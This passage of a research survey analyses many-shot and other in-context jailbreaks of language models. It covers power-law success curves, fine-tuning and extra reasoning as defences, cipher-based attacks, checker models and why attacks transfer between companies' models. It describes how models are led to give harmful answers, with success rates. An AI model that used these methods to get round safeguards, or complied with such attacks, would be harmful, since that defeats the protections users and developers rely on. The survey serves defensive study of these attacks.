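2C·m^(−α) = C·n^(−α), so m = 2^(1/α)·n

If α is 0.5, m is four times n, so after training the same effect takes four times as many examples, but it still occurs. If α is 0.25, the same doubling of C multiplies the number of examples by 16. This kind of training therefore gives more protection to a model that learns slowly from its prompt.

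The table shows the probability of the harmful answer for three hypothetical models, all with K = 0. The first is the baseline. Training has doubled C in the second and halved α in the third.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
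| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Each probability in the second column equals the one a row higher in the first column, so the whole curve has moved down by one row. With few examples, doubling C looks much better than reducing α. The two trained models are equally safe at 16 examples, and beyond that the one with the smaller α is safer. A developer who tested only short prompts would therefore choose the training that is less safe against long ones.

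This also differs from the theorem of Wei and colleagues, which implies that lowering λ through training adds a fixed number to the examples an attacker needs. Under the power law, raising C through training multiplies that number, which is better for the developer. In both cases, a long enough prompt still succeeds unless K is large.

Anthropic's researchers then trained models against the attack itself. They fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to attack prompts containing up to ten examples, then tested it on prompts with up to 30. In a second experiment, on an early version of a smaller Claude 2.0 model, they mixed attack prompts into reinforcement learning, where a preference model penalised harmful replies. Both methods raised C and left α almost unchanged. In the second experiment, raising the share of attack prompts to as much as half of the training mix made no qualitative difference.

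By the end of fine-tuning, the model had learned to give harmless answers as readily without harmless examples in the prompt as with them. But it still learned from harmful examples. Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

A delay can still be useful, because if the context window is limited and C is high enough, the prompt an attacker needs may not fit. The researchers accepted that this might be enough for some products, but doubted that it would last, because combining the examples with another jailbreak could lower C again and undo part of the delay. Context windows have also grown a great deal since then. Anthropic had more success with methods that screen or alter a prompt before the model reads it.

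The 2024 experiments establish only that more of the same training was not enough for Claude 2.0, so training might still be able to change α. The targeted training used prompts with at most ten examples, which gave the model no practice in refusing after a long run of them. The researchers left open that a different kind of fine-tuning might work, and the flatter curve in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* a year later suggests that it can.

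### Tests on newer models

Later studies have mostly measured success rates, which don't always rise with the number of examples. Kim and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models and found that when the prompt opened with a hostile instruction, success rose at first, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. Fitting more examples into the same length mainly changed when the fall began. Their experiments with filler text also cast doubt on the role of the examples' content.

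This need not contradict the power law, which describes an average of log-probabilities. That average can rise because extremely unlikely answers become slightly more likely, even as the model answers a smaller share of requests. The power law therefore doesn't imply that more examples always produce more harmful answers.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. They began with arithmetic, where it is clear whether an attack has succeeded. The model had to solve a problem while ignoring a marked stretch of text, which the researchers filled with examples of wrong answers, such as replying "42" to every question. Attacks with more examples succeeded more often. But for any fixed number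 of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning, even though it had not been trained against the attack.

In one arithmetic test, the examples showed the right answer multiplied by seven. The attack failed on a model that did very little reasoning, apparently because the model couldn't carry out the pattern. The attack began to work when the model did somewhat more reasoning, but stopped working when it did more still.

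On harmful requests, many-shot prompts succeeded against the two models less than 5% of the time. On a reworded set of the same requests, the success rate reached 25%, and additional reasoning did not clearly help the models resist. Zaremba and colleagues read the answers and found the task fairly ambiguous. Many of these requests have a general, permissible answer that a judge might or might not count as a successful attack.

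In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the attack on undefended models as a baseline for their defence. On HarmBench it succeeded 63.5% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and about 10% against both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success generally rose as the number of examples went from 32 to 256, though against Llama 3.1 8B it peaked at 64. The success rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% against a small Qwen model, and ended at 10.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3.

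The study's main results give the Qwen model's rate with 32 examples as 39.5%, but its discussion of longer prompts gives 22.0% for 32 examples and 39.5% for the largest number tested. The other baseline rates, including those of about 10%, may therefore also come from longer prompts than labelled.

Chen and colleagues also examined two small open models' internal patterns for the same harmful request after one, two, four, eight and 16 examples. After one example, the pattern lay among those for harmful requests. It moved steadily away as examples were added, and after 16 it lay entirely among those for harmless requests. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the signal for harm remains. The two-dimensional projection that Chen and colleagues used may not be able to separate the signals for refusal and harm.

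Chen and colleagues explain the drift as "implicit fine-tuning". In ordinary fine-tuning, each example moves the weights a small step that makes its answer more probable. They argue that an example in the prompt shifts the model's internal activity in roughly the way such a step would, although the stored weights stay the same. Their formula adds up the steps from all N examples and multiplies the sum by η/N, where η is a step size. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average, so ten similar examples would move the model no further than one, unless η also grew with N. The formula therefore makes the direction of the drift plausible but doesn't account for its growth, which Chen and colleagues set out to explain.

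Two 2026 studies that include GPT-5.4 appear to disagree. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, gave it harmful demonstrations in plain question-and-answer form and recorded no successes. They concluded that training has hardened leading models against this simplest version of the attack. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) covers models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, and reports that success rose with every increase in the number of harmful demonstrations, on every model and for every type of attack. Success also rose with the share of harmful demonstrations in the prompt, while harmless ones lowered it. This agrees with the Bayesian account but conflicts with Kim and colleagues, who found that harmless examples weakened refusals in Llama models.

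Both results can be true. Polyakov and Kuznetsov used only a few examples and 50 attempts per condition, and zero successes in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. Claude 2.0 had also seemed immune at five examples. A steady rise doesn't show how high the rate finally gets, and results for prompts with images may not hold for text alone.

Plain repeated demonstrations succeeded much less often against the commercial models in these later tests than against GPT-4 in 2023, at the lengths the researchers tried. The reason could be a larger C, in which case the attack would still work with more demonstrations, or a smaller α or higher K, in which case training has changed how the models learn from harmful examples. Success rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Chen and colleagues had no access to the token probabilities of the commercial models they tested.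 The developers have those probabilities and could publish the fitted curves without releasing any prompts.

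## Are more capable models easier or harder to jailbreak this way?

More capable models can be easier to jailbreak when the attack requires a skill that weaker models lack. For example, an attack that teaches the model a difficult code works only if the model can learn the code. But a more capable model may also be better at recognising a harmful request and refusing it. The evidence so far suggests that capability matters less than how much work the company has put into safeguards.

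Comparisons between models often confuse size, amount of reasoning and safety effort. Size is the number of weights, and larger models have usually also had more pretraining. The amount of reasoning is how much computation a model spends on intermediate steps before it answers, which a developer can change without changing the weights. Safety effort includes safety training, testing and added safeguards such as classifiers. A new release often changes all three, so comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't show which change made it easier or harder to jailbreak.

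### Attacks that need a capable model

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) used coded messages to ask GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4 for 11 kinds of unsafe content, in English and Chinese. With the most effective English code, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers 23.7% of the time on average and GPT-4 72.1%. With the most effective Chinese code, the figures were 17.4% and 45.2%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models are generally less safe when they communicate in code.

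Their detailed figures support a narrower conclusion. For requests about crime, people read 50 answers per code and judged whether each made sense. Many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers made no sense, and a garbled answer is unlikely to count as unsafe. Dividing the share of unsafe answers by the share that made sense roughly estimates how often each model complied when it could use the code.

| Code | Model | Made sense | Unsafe | Unsafe share of those that made sense |
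|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 37.2% | about 78% |
| English | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.3% | about 68% |
| Chinese, first code | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 39.2% | about 75% |
| Chinese, first code | GPT-4 | 98% | 46.2% | about 47% |
| Chinese, second code | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 26.6% | about 37% |
| Chinese, second code | GPT-4 | 98% | 10.7% | about 11% |

By this estimate, GPT-4 was no more willing than GPT-3.5 Turbo to give an unsafe answer, and in Chinese it was less willing. It gave more unsafe answers in two of the three codes because it could use those codes much more reliably.

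A model can understand a code without complying with harmful requests written in it. Claude 2's answers in the English code made sense 96% of the time, and none were unsafe. In another version of the test, the largest Llama 2 model gave no unsafe answers, while 16% and 24% of the answers from two smaller ones were unsafe. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a safety prompt in the online demo they used for the large model may explain its result, in which case size didn't cause the difference.

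The codes that worked in 2023 were probably in the models' pretraining data. When Yuan and colleagues invented letter-level codes, the models could not learn them from the prompt. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught newer models invented codes in the prompt, which makes theirs the clearer case of an in-context jailbreak. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku. A further analysis included Llama 3.1 and Gemini models.

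On the 320 requests from HarmBench, success rates ranged from 59.1% to 86.3%. Huang and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of several tries worked, so these rates are higher than for a single try. Weaker models often failed to learn the harder codes and produced incoherent text. When the researchers compared models in the same family over a range of codes, the attack reached its highest success rate on the most capable one, and they concluded that the attack grows stronger with scale.

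Their main results are less consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest success rate, but the attack worked less often on GPT-4o than on the smaller GPT-4o mini, and less often on Claude 3 Opus than on Claude 3 Haiku. Huang and colleagues note that they used a later release of GPT-4o with stronger safety training. That training may have outweighed the model's greater ability to learn the codes.

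Huang and colleagues also question whether mismatched generalisation explains the attack. They suggest that translating to and from a code leaves a model too little computation to recognise harmful content. The models did worse on a general-knowledge test as the codes became harder, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that refusals failed for the same reason. If overload is the cause, a future model that can easily use a given code should refuse again, whereas if the cause is a gap in safety training, the model will keep complying until developers fill the gap.

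Newer models can use a wider range of codes. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced only gibberish when taught its codes, while Gemini 3 and models in the GPT-5 series could communicate in them. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on codes, to science questions. Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several codes that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not, and the more capable models generally lost less answer quality. Because the questions were multiple-choice and came from standard tests, the experiment measured how well the models worked under a jailbreak and gives little evidence about how often they would refuse.

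Greater capability can also help attackers who don't use codes. Anthropic's many-shot study found that larger models often learned faster from repeated examples. But some simpler attacks work better on weaker models. In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues found that one popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50% of those to GPT-4, while their most complex attacks did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

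### Understanding and refusing

A model that can decode a request can also, in principle, recognize that it is harmful. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) tested prompt injection by planting coded instructions in material used by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). In one test, the open model Qwen3.8-27B decoded the instruction 78.4% of the time but acted on it only 7.9% of the time. Records of its work show that it sometimes identified the decoded text as an attack and stopped. Some runs with Claude models ended with a refusal from Anthropic's interface, but the researchers could not tell whether the model or a separate safeguard had refused.

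Models don't always make this connection. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 100 harmful requests, once stated outright and once split into separate pieces of information from which the model had to infer the request. Without added context, the models responded safely to an average of 100% of stated requests and 52% to 60% of inferred ones, depending on the kind of inference. With 64,000 tokens of context, those averages fell to 95% and 40% to 45%.

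The models were good at inferring harmless requests presented in the same way, so Fu and colleagues conclude that poor comprehension can't explain the whole gap. The models often worked out what the prompt was asking for but did not reliably refuse it. This attack doesn't teach the model anything, so it isn't strictly an in-context jailbreak, but it does show that a model can be better at understanding indirect requests than at refusing them.

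### More time to reason

If a model has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it, more reasoning might help. Zaremba and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by varying how much of it o1-preview and o1-mini did. Each model's weights stayed the same, so differences between its results could not come from size or safety training.

In their many-shot tests, more reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks on arithmetic towards zero but did not clearly help with harmful requests. It did help against a set of 35 known jailbreaks. The researchers also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break OpenAI's rules at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they were attacking. The testers succeeded at every level, but they needed more attempts when the model reasoned more, with an average of 11.0 at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest.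 When the researchers reused prompts that had worked at other levels, 36% succeeded at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety rules to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law to an unusual case, but it can't close a loophole. This would explain why reasoning worked well on arithmetic, where the rule was explicit, and poorly on requests where people disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules.

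Two other exceptions concern the length of the reasoning. Some prompts made the models, especially o1-mini, more vulnerable by leading them to reason less. The company can detect this because it can see when a model has used unusually little computation. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the typical case. In those cases it sometimes seemed stuck in an unproductive loop. However, a prompt that is hard to handle could cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

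Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights, and found much the same division. With a reasoning limit of 16,000 tokens, one model ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35% with a limit of 100. The prompts in that test included an explicit rule to ignore such instructions. Refusal rates barely changed on harmful requests, where the prompt contained no such rule.

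Wu and colleagues also point out that reasoning can itself contain harmful content. If each token of reasoning has at least a small chance p of revealing something harmful, then the chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p were 1 in 10,000 (an invented value), this would be 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, longer reasoning lowered the models' safety scores on harmful requests by 20 to 40 percentage points. This matters most for open models and services that display the reasoning. Many commercial providers hide it, but Wu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover it.

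More recent results don't show that reasoning is reliable protection either. Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning made models refuse inferred requests more often but did not close the gap. In a pilot test in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), one open model complied with 27% of harmful requests when its reasoning was very short and 80% when a prompt made it unusually long.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a possible explanation for these mixed results. Across its experiments, extra reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, and model size did not explain the pattern. The hypothesis is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the training data, because the model can then apply what it learned from that data to a new combination of those parts. If that is right, reasoning can add to safety training but can't replace it.

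### Size compared with safety effort

Size alone seems to do little to protect a model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested several families of models on classification tasks, such as detecting spam, and found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. When trained on attacks, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to improve. At every size studied, additional computation helped the attacker more than the defender. Extrapolating the trend suggests that defenders might gain the advantage with much larger models.

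*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven open models and found that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger ones, with a correlation of −0.64. With so few models, this was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Two models of nearly the same size, with 7 and 8 billion weights, had attack success rates of 62.0% and 18.4%, so something other than size must have made a large difference.

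Capability, as measured by test scores, is also a weak guide to robustness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that the more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but that the biggest improvements came from companies' targeted investment in safeguards. The competition covered many kinds of attack, so the relationship could be different for in-context jailbreaks alone.

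Davies also gives an example from a single model, which separates the effect of safety work from that of size and reasoning better than comparing different models does. The institute's experts needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in that model, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to the work companies had put into guarding against biological misuse. Part of the difference may also arise because, as the institute notes, harmful requests are easier to block in areas with few legitimate uses.

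### Must a safeguard be as capable as the model?

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that scaling up models would not solve the problem. Larger models are still trained on objectives that compete with safety, and they gain abilities that safety training may not cover, which could make mismatched generalisation worse. The researchers concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity". For example, a filter that can't decode a cipher can't detect a harmful request written in it. Two years later, the UK AI Security Institute made the same point about monitoring models that are weaker than the models they monitor.

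*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives the argument some mathematical support. Its proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles take a minimum amount of time to solve. Under this assumption, a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model behind it can't reliably distinguish some harmful prompts from ordinary ones, even though the model has time to interpret them. The proof uses a language model constructed to read these prompts, so it doesn't show that any commercial model could. It also covers only the time available to the filter, which is one part of what Wei and colleagues mean by sophistication.

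Huang and colleagues tested the principle directly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using another model to check both the prompts and the answers. Without these checks, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of HarmBench requests. They also sent 100 harmless requests in the same codes to see how many the checks would block by mistake.

| Model doing the checks | Effect on attack success | Harmless requests blocked |
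|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 points lower | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Close to zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 points lower | None |

Using a checker as capable as its target was clearly not enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was exactly as capable as the model it was checking, and it lowered the attack success rate by only ten points while tripling the number of calls to the model. Fu and colleagues' results show a similar problem within a single model, which often fails to refuse requests it has understood. A model can understand a request without having learned to treat it as harmful, and a checker that shares the target's training may miss the same harmful requests.

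The test also casts some doubt on whether parity is necessary. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but did so by blocking almost everything. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, but the harmless requests it blocked were also in invented codes, which few ordinary users would send. A company could use a weaker classifier if it were willing to block text that the classifier can't read. This would inconvenience people with good reasons to send unusual formats, such as programmers working with encoded data, and the experiment did not measure how often the classifier would block them.

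## Why does the weakness appear in models from different companies?

A jailbreak can appear in models from different companies in three ways. The same text may work unchanged on a second model. An attacker may keep the general idea and rewrite the text until the second model complies. Or both models may have the same weakness independently, because both learn from their prompts.

Strictly speaking, an attack transfers only if its text is unchanged. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transferability as the ability of a jailbreak prompt optimised for one model to cause harmful behaviour in another, even one with a different design or training data. Rewriting the text is adaptation, because the attacker uses the second model's answers to improve the attack. If each model has the weakness independently, the weakness is shared, and no attack has to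 move between models. Anthropic's many-shot study, in which repeated examples worked on models from four companies, fits this description.

The difference matters to defenders because an attacker can develop a transferable attack privately on an open model, so the company behind the target sees only the finished prompt. Adapting an attack takes repeated attempts on the target, which the company's monitoring may catch. If the models share a weakness, blocking any one prompt doesn't remove it, because the next attacker can write new examples.

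Published results don't always distinguish attacks that transfer unchanged between models from attacks that people adapted for each model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) took successful attacks from a public competition against AI agents and tested them on models they had not been written for. The attacks worked best on their original targets, but enough of them worked on other models that the researchers warned of correlated failures across AI systems. In a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which the researchers caution may have inflated the transfer they observed.

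### The 2023 transfer results

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known evidence of transfer in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used a program to generate strings of text that made small open models comply with harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models whose weights they could not see. The strings contain nothing for a model to learn from, so they are not in-context jailbreaks, but the experiment is still the usual reference point for transfer of any kind. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each commercial model answered.

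| Model | No attack | One string | Any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Most people quote the last column, which favors the attacker because a request counts as answered if any of the strings worked. For Google's PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight answers per attempt and counted a success if any was harmful. Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat different rates for the two GPT models, including 53.6% for GPT-4.

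Zou and colleagues were cautious about the high success rate against GPT-3.5. They had developed the strings mainly on Vicuna, a family of open models that other researchers had trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Vicuna was therefore partly a copy of the target, and attacks on image-recognition systems were already known to transfer much better between a model and its copy than between independent models. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this explanation with similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. They also thought that a filter in Claude's chat interface might account for some of its apparent resistance. But the strings also worked to some extent on Google's and Anthropic's models, which had no such connection to Vicuna. The researchers took this as a sign that some transfer is to be expected between any models trained on similar sources.

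Later work found much less transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) generated new strings by the same method, using the same groups of source models, and tried them on 13 open models. They used a more varied set of requests and judged the answers with a classifier, whereas Zou and colleagues had relied partly on matching stock phrases. The strings worked on only some of the models. They did not increase harmful answers from the one model tested in each of the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Developers had trained all three on people's or models' preferences between answers, by reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation.

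Meade and colleagues then developed strings directly on models of this kind. Those strings did not reliably work even on a larger or smaller model from the same family. Models that had learned to refuse only by fine-tuning on sample answers were much easier to attack, including with strings developed on other models.

Meade and colleagues saw little transfer to GPT-4 but did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, so the 2023 results were real. They point out that the companies may have patched their models in the meantime, since Zou and colleagues had told the companies about the attack before publishing. They claim only that this method does not reliably find widely transferable strings, not that such strings can't exist. The word "universal" in the 2023 paper's title was therefore an overstatement.

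Transfer also depends on direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) compared two small open models and found that strings transferred better from the more robust model to the less robust one than in the opposite direction. A single transfer rate for a pair of models can therefore be misleading, because much of it may reflect how weak the target is.

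### Similar representations or similar behaviour?

A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called its representation of the text. Two models have similar representations if roughly the same pairs of texts get similar numbers in both. Angell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* that this similarity is why a jailbreak that works on one model can also work on another.

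Researchers tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models, giving 380 combinations of a source model and a different target model. They measured how similar each pair's representations were using only harmless prompts, so that the measure would not simply reflect a shared reaction to an attack. Both the similarity of the two models' representations and the jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted whether it would transfer.

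The correlation could have another cause, such as a common developer, so Angell and colleagues also ran an experiment. In each of three pairs of models, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless questions, a process called distillation. To preserve the first model's safeguards, they also trained it on its own refusals. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. These are large changes, since few of the original pairs had scored above 0.5.

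They then took the jailbreaks that scored at least a threshold τ on the source model and measured transfer as their average success on the target model. They varied τ from 0.5 to 0.9 so that the result would not depend on one definition of a strong jailbreak. Transfer rose in all three pairs at every threshold, although the training had involved no harmful answers.

This is good evidence that learning from another model's answers makes jailbreaks transfer more easily. It is weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because distillation also changes how a model words its answers and which instructions it follows. The timing doesn't quite match either, since similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer showed a different pattern. Angell and colleagues plausibly attribute this to measuring similarity in only one layer of each model.

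Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show that similar representations are not strictly necessary. Take a simple model whose output is

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where x is the input, φ(x) is its representation and w is the set of weights that turns the representation into an output. Now build a second model that scrambles the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts the weights to compensate:

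φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw, so w′ · φ′(x) = w · φ(x)

The two models look different inside but give the same output for every input, so any text that jailbreaks the first must also jailbreak the second.

By contrast, an attack that adds a disturbance δ directly to each model's internal representation changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are usually different. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest such attack on the first model has an effect on the second that is, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) times as large, or about 1% with 4,096 dimensions. That effect is equally likely to push the output in the intended direction or the opposite one.

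Gupta and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with this. Attacks on the internal numbers of eight language models almost never worked on other models. Text attacks did transfer between models that accept images as well as text, with success rates from zero to 100% depending on the target. They seemed to transfer best between models built on the same language model.

An in-context jailbreak is text, so two models need only respond to text in similar ways for it to transfer between them. The finding about representations can still hold in practice, because models with similar representations usually behave similarly too. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers by their answers alone and placed models that answered alike close together. A model's position helped predict how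 susceptible it was to jailbreaks, even when the questions used to place it were harmless. They also applied defences tuned on one model to others. A defence from the model nearest in behaviour worked slightly better than one from a model by the same provider (4.1%, p = 0.004).

Angell and colleagues also found that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher jailbreaks. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit what the models have in common, whereas ciphers depend on each model's quirks. A simpler explanation is that some of the target models could not read the cipher, as several weaker models could not in the studies of taught codes. In either case, a taught code will often need adapting to a new model, and repeated demonstrations in ordinary language should transfer more readily.

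### Data, safety training and borrowed answers

The most obvious possible cause of the shared weakness is training data, since all the large companies train on much of the public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose answers were already known, and found that the models made similar mistakes. The errors of any two models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper lists overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons, but we can't tell from the correlations alone which of these are responsible.

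Jailbreaks that work across models also don't show that the models are unusually alike. Some questions are hard for everyone, so even unrelated models would make some of the same errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected, and that a different baseline can drastically change the conclusion. Similarly, a very strong jailbreak prompt will work on most models and a weak one on almost none, whatever the models have in common.

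Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested the role of data directly by training models that differed in known ways. They did three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 data collections, then safety-trained two copies of each resulting model on the same examples in different orders. This produced 150 models of about a billion weights each. Every model answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers calculated how closely the prompts that worked on one model matched those that worked on another, for every pair of models.

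| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run, pretraining data and safety data | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data and safety data | 0.811 |
| Safety data only | 0.779 |

Pretraining a model again on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Shared pretraining data therefore explains little about why a particular prompt works on two models. The data had more effect on how often jailbreaks worked overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

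Similar safety training could also explain the shared weakness. In Meade and colleagues' tests, the strings worked much better on models that had learned to refuse by fine-tuning alone than on models trained on preferences. To check whether their own result depended on the safety data, Chang and colleagues trained three of their pretrained models again with a different set of safety examples. Models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than models from different runs, by almost the same margin (0.178, compared with 0.175).

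These models were tiny by commercial standards. The automated judge also missed many refusals, so it put the average compliance rate at 53%, which the researchers corrected to 28% after checking a sample by hand. The main result still held when people labelled the answers of four models. However, the prompts covered many kinds of jailbreak, and an attack with hundreds of demonstrations might depend less on the chance details of one training run.

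Companies also train models on the answers of other companies' models, which could carry weaknesses across. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far it does, using the smallest number of attacks that together break every model in a group. For eight models, that number is one if a single attack breaks them all and eight if each needs its own. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large groups, so they estimated it by repeatedly looking for an attack that would break as many of the remaining models as possible.

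For eight models from five providers, the average was 5.4 attacks. It fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight on answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on a Claude model's answers. In a less varied group of six models, the first round of training made little difference (3.3 to 3.1), but the second reduced the average to 1.7.

Part of this fall could be because fine-tuning often weakens a model's safeguards. Weaker models take fewer attacks to break, even if their weaknesses don't overlap any more than before. During the training of a third group, of ten small models, average individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15.0%. This suggests that overlap did increase, though a comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated sources would give stronger evidence. The attacks were again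 mostly machine-optimised strings.

Of these explanations, borrowed answers have the best support, because transfer and shared weaknesses both increased when researchers trained models on another model's answers. Borrowed answers probably have this effect partly by making the models' representations more similar. Similar safety training may matter too, but the models that Meade and colleagues compared also differed in other ways. Shared pretraining data seems to matter less than one might assume, at least for which prompts work. But all the controlled experiments used open models. Companies keep their safety data private, so outsiders can't tell how similar it is.

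Models from different companies can share this weakness even without similar training, because any model that is good at in-context learning can continue a pattern in its prompt. Every company wants its model to be good at that. This shared ability also explains why attackers keep finding new wordings of the same idea. Similar training helps to explain why the same wording works on more than one company's model.

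### Uneven results across companies and releases

Two studies published in 2026 by the security firm Adversa AI found that models differed in their resistance to one type of in-context jailbreak. This suggests that in-context learning is not the only cause of the weakness, since it should make every capable model about equally weak. In the first study, some of one company's models resisted completely while others, including a newer one, did not. In the second, 36 of 100 model configurations from 17 vendors resisted every attempt, and the vendor predicted the result better than the model's size or release date did.

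Adversa AI sells security services for AI systems, so it gains from findings that alarm potential customers. It also relied on an automated judge, which can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. Jailbreaks often worked on the newer model in the first study but almost never in the second. The model's developer might have updated it, or the two tests might have used different settings. Either way, a single result of this kind is weak evidence of how the product behaves today.

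The broad pattern is more believable than any single score. All of the tested models can learn from a prompt, yet the attack never succeeded against over a third of the configurations. With about 250 attempts each, a configuration with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, but that is far below the highest rates measured. So in-context learning makes this kind of attack possible, and a company's training and safeguards seem to determine whether it succeeds. The importance of the vendor fits Meade and colleagues' finding that the type of safety training matters, since a company presumably reuses much of its training method across models.

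Attacks that develop over a conversation seem to work on more models. Cisco (2026) tested 15 closed models and found that attacks over several turns succeeded against all of them at a significant rate. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the same researchers had reported in November 2025 that open models were two to ten times as vulnerable to such attacks as to single messages. Cisco sells AI security products too. Its result is better evidence of a shared weakness than of transfer, because an attacker who sees each reply can adapt the next message to the model.

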